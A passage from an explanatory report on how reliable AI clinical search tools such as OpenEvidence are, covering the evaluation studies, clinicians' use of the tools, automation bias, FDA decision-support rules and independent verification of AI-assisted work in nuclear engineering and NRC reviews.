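Each winner had an advantage because the questions came from people who had already chosen that kind of tool. OpenEvidence's lead in accuracy fell to 14 points on questions from HealthBench. OpenEvidence also ran the survey for Feng and colleagues and paid the raters, though the researchers had no affiliation with the company. It emailed 12,000 physicians, of whom only 1.2% completed the evaluation, and about half of those had OpenEvidence accounts.

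Neither study shows whether curated sources improve answers, because both compared whole products. OpenEvidence and GPT-5.2 differ in their underlying models, instructions and writing style as well as their sources, and the medical companies don't publish their designs. A curated collection might have improved the answers while a weaker language model worsened them by more. To isolate the effect of source weighting, researchers would have to keep the model, instructions and documents the same and switch only the weighting on and off.

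The ratings of sources are also weak evidence. The clinicians in the *Nature Medicine* study did not rate source quality. In the main analysis by Feng and colleagues, physicians judged which answer had more authoritative sources without seeing the citations, so an answer could have won by naming a guideline in its text. Results were similar among physicians who did see citations, but raters hardly agreed on which answers were easier to verify (weighted kappa 0.09).

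The products have changed since June. OpenEvidence added EvidenceGrade in July, as Pennic (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI*. In September it released three new models for clinicians, according to Bruce (2026) in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*.

Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) tested decisions more directly in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, examining how urgently the tool advises patients to seek care. An earlier test found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of true emergencies. A tool that errs towards caution avoids that danger but can send people to hospital unnecessarily, so a test of decisions should count both kinds of error.

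### What clinicians ask

How much these errors matter depends on how clinicians use the tools. On October 15, 2026, *JAMA* published a study of about 271 million questions that 952,008 US clinicians asked OpenEvidence between January 2024 and June 2026. Monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265, according to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026).

Of physicians' questions, 33.1% concerned treatment and management, and 13.9% concerned diagnosis. Jeannot (2026), in *OpenEvidence : qui l'utilise, pour quelles questions et avec quels risques ?*, notes that most published evaluations cover diagnosis or exam questions. They therefore provide little evidence about the choice of a treatment or dose, where relying on a withdrawn guideline or a study of patients unlike the one being treated can cause direct harm.

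Depending on the specialty, between 35% and 88% of questions fell outside the physician's field, with the highest share in emergency medicine. That figure may overstate unfamiliarity, because a question about a heart attack could count as cardiology even though emergency physicians treat heart attacks routinely. Even so, Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* quotes Anupam Jena, one of the study's leaders, who considers physicians' use of AI for questions outside their field a main finding.

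Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence. The journal also has an interest, because its publisher lets the tool use the full text of *JAMA* and its sister journals, according to AMA's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*. These interests cast less doubt on a count of questions than they would on a claim of accuracy, which the study did not make. It did not measure whether the answers were right or what happened to patients.

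### Will an expert notice a poor source?

Developers often rely on the expert who reads the answer to catch a bad source. That works only if the expert opens the source and recognises the problem. If e is the share of answers that rely on an unsuitable source, o is how often the expert opens it, and d is how often an expert who opens it spots the problem, then the share of answers with an unnoticed problem is:

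missed = e × (1 − o × d)

Suppose 5% of answers rely on an unsuitable source, and physicians who open one recognise the problem 70% of the time. If they open every source, the problem goes unnoticed in 1.5% of all answers. If they open one in five, the figure is 4.3%, and if they open one in a hundred, it is almost the full 5%.

People seldom open citations. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that Google users clicked a link in an AI summary on only 1% of visits to pages with a summary. In a 2020 study of Wikipedia, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues found about one click on a reference for every 300 page views. Clinicians have more at stake and probably check more often, but they have little time. In the test by Lotan and colleagues, OpenEvidence gave an average of 33 citations per prompt, which would take over an hour to check at two minutes each. The company could publish data from its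 logs on how often clinicians open a source, and whether they do so more often outside their own field.

Opening the source may not be enough because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's advice even when it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions, some deliberately wrong, that supposedly came from an AI system.

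| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Least | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Most | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped considerably, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the cases wrong when given a bad suggestion. A physician working outside their own field may perform more like the least experienced group.

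The bias also affects physicians who use language models. In a 2025 trial, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases, with advice from ChatGPT, to 44 physicians who had all taken a course on using AI. Those who got correct advice on every case scored 85% for diagnosis, while those who got wrong advice on three cases scored 73%.

These experiments tested wrong advice rather than poor citations, so they don't show how often a physician would miss a weak source. They do show that having a person involved is not a reliable safeguard. An interface can make checking easier by showing the supporting passage, its date and the patients it covers beside each claim. For a high-risk claim such as a dose, it could require the physician to open the passage first.

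### What the FDA expects of the reader

US law relies partly on this check. Software that advises health professionals can avoid regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions that Congress set in 2016. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains them in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, which it revised in January 2026:

1. The software does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
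2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records, peer-reviewed studies or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The second condition covers the kinds of sources a medical RAG system uses. Besides studies and guidelines, the FDA accepts other information independently verified as accurate and reliable. This sets a minimum standard but doesn't rank the sources that meet it. A case report and a large randomised trial can both qualify as peer-reviewed studies, and old guidelines can qualify alongside new ones.

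For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language which patients the software is for, how it reaches its recommendations and what evidence supports them. A link to a long paper would do this poorly. The agency also recognises that a professional may have no time for an independent review in an emergency, so software for urgent decisions may not qualify.

The condition concerns what the software lets a professional do, so a tool could meet it by showing every source clearly, even if few physicians ever opened one.

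### Independent checks in nuclear engineering

Nuclear rules go further by requiring someone other than the original designer to verify a safety-related design (10 CFR Part 50, Appendix B, Criterion III). The verifier may work for the same organisation and can review the design, repeat the calculation by another method or test the result.

At plants that have committed to NQA-1, ASME's quality standard for nuclear facilities, a design review must consider whether the engineer selected the right inputs. If an engineer bases a design on a pressure value from a search assistant such as NIVA, the reviewer should therefore check that value against the controlled document.

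NQA-1 also covers software used for design calculations. An organisation must either verify the program before use or check its results in each application. Advance verification suits a program that always gives the same output for the same input. It is harder for a language model. Two runs of RADIANT-LLM, for example, differed greatly despite identical settings. For a value that affects safety, checking each result is the more realistic option.

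A second check helps most when it is independent. If two engineers each independently overlook 30% of errors, only 9% get past both. But if the second engineer reads only the passage that the tool gave the first, a correctly quoted limit for the wrong reactor could mislead both. The second engineer should start from the plant's own licensing documents.

The company stays responsible for what it sends to the regulator, whether a person or a program drafted it. Section 50.9 of the NRC's regulations requires information from applicants and licensees to be complete and accurate in all material respects.

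### AI in the NRC's own reviews

The NRC also uses AI to review company submissions. In June 2026, its chief data officer, Basia Sall, said that the technology was shortening licensing reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). The agency has a strong reason to work faster, since Executive Order 14300 also called for an 18-month limit on decisions about new reactors.

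Months saved do not measure accuracy. A review can take less time because staff find documents faster, or because they miss a problem and ask fewer questions.

Researchers have measured accuracy on similar work, though not with the NRC's tools. Jeon and colleagues' agent answered most questions about NuScale's report correctly, but sometimes without all the evidence. Mandelli and colleagues found critical errors in their system's first draft. These results support using AI to find passages and prepare drafts for staff to check, but not letting it decide whether a design complies.

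The NRC could test its tools on reviews it has already completed. It could give a tool an original application and count the staff-identified problems it found and the false alarms it produced. If staff had raised 100 valid problems and the tool found 90, the ten it missed would matter more than the 90% detection rate, because one could concern emergency cooling. The agency would need to use reviews that the model had not seen in training, which is difficult because the NRC publishes so many of its documents.
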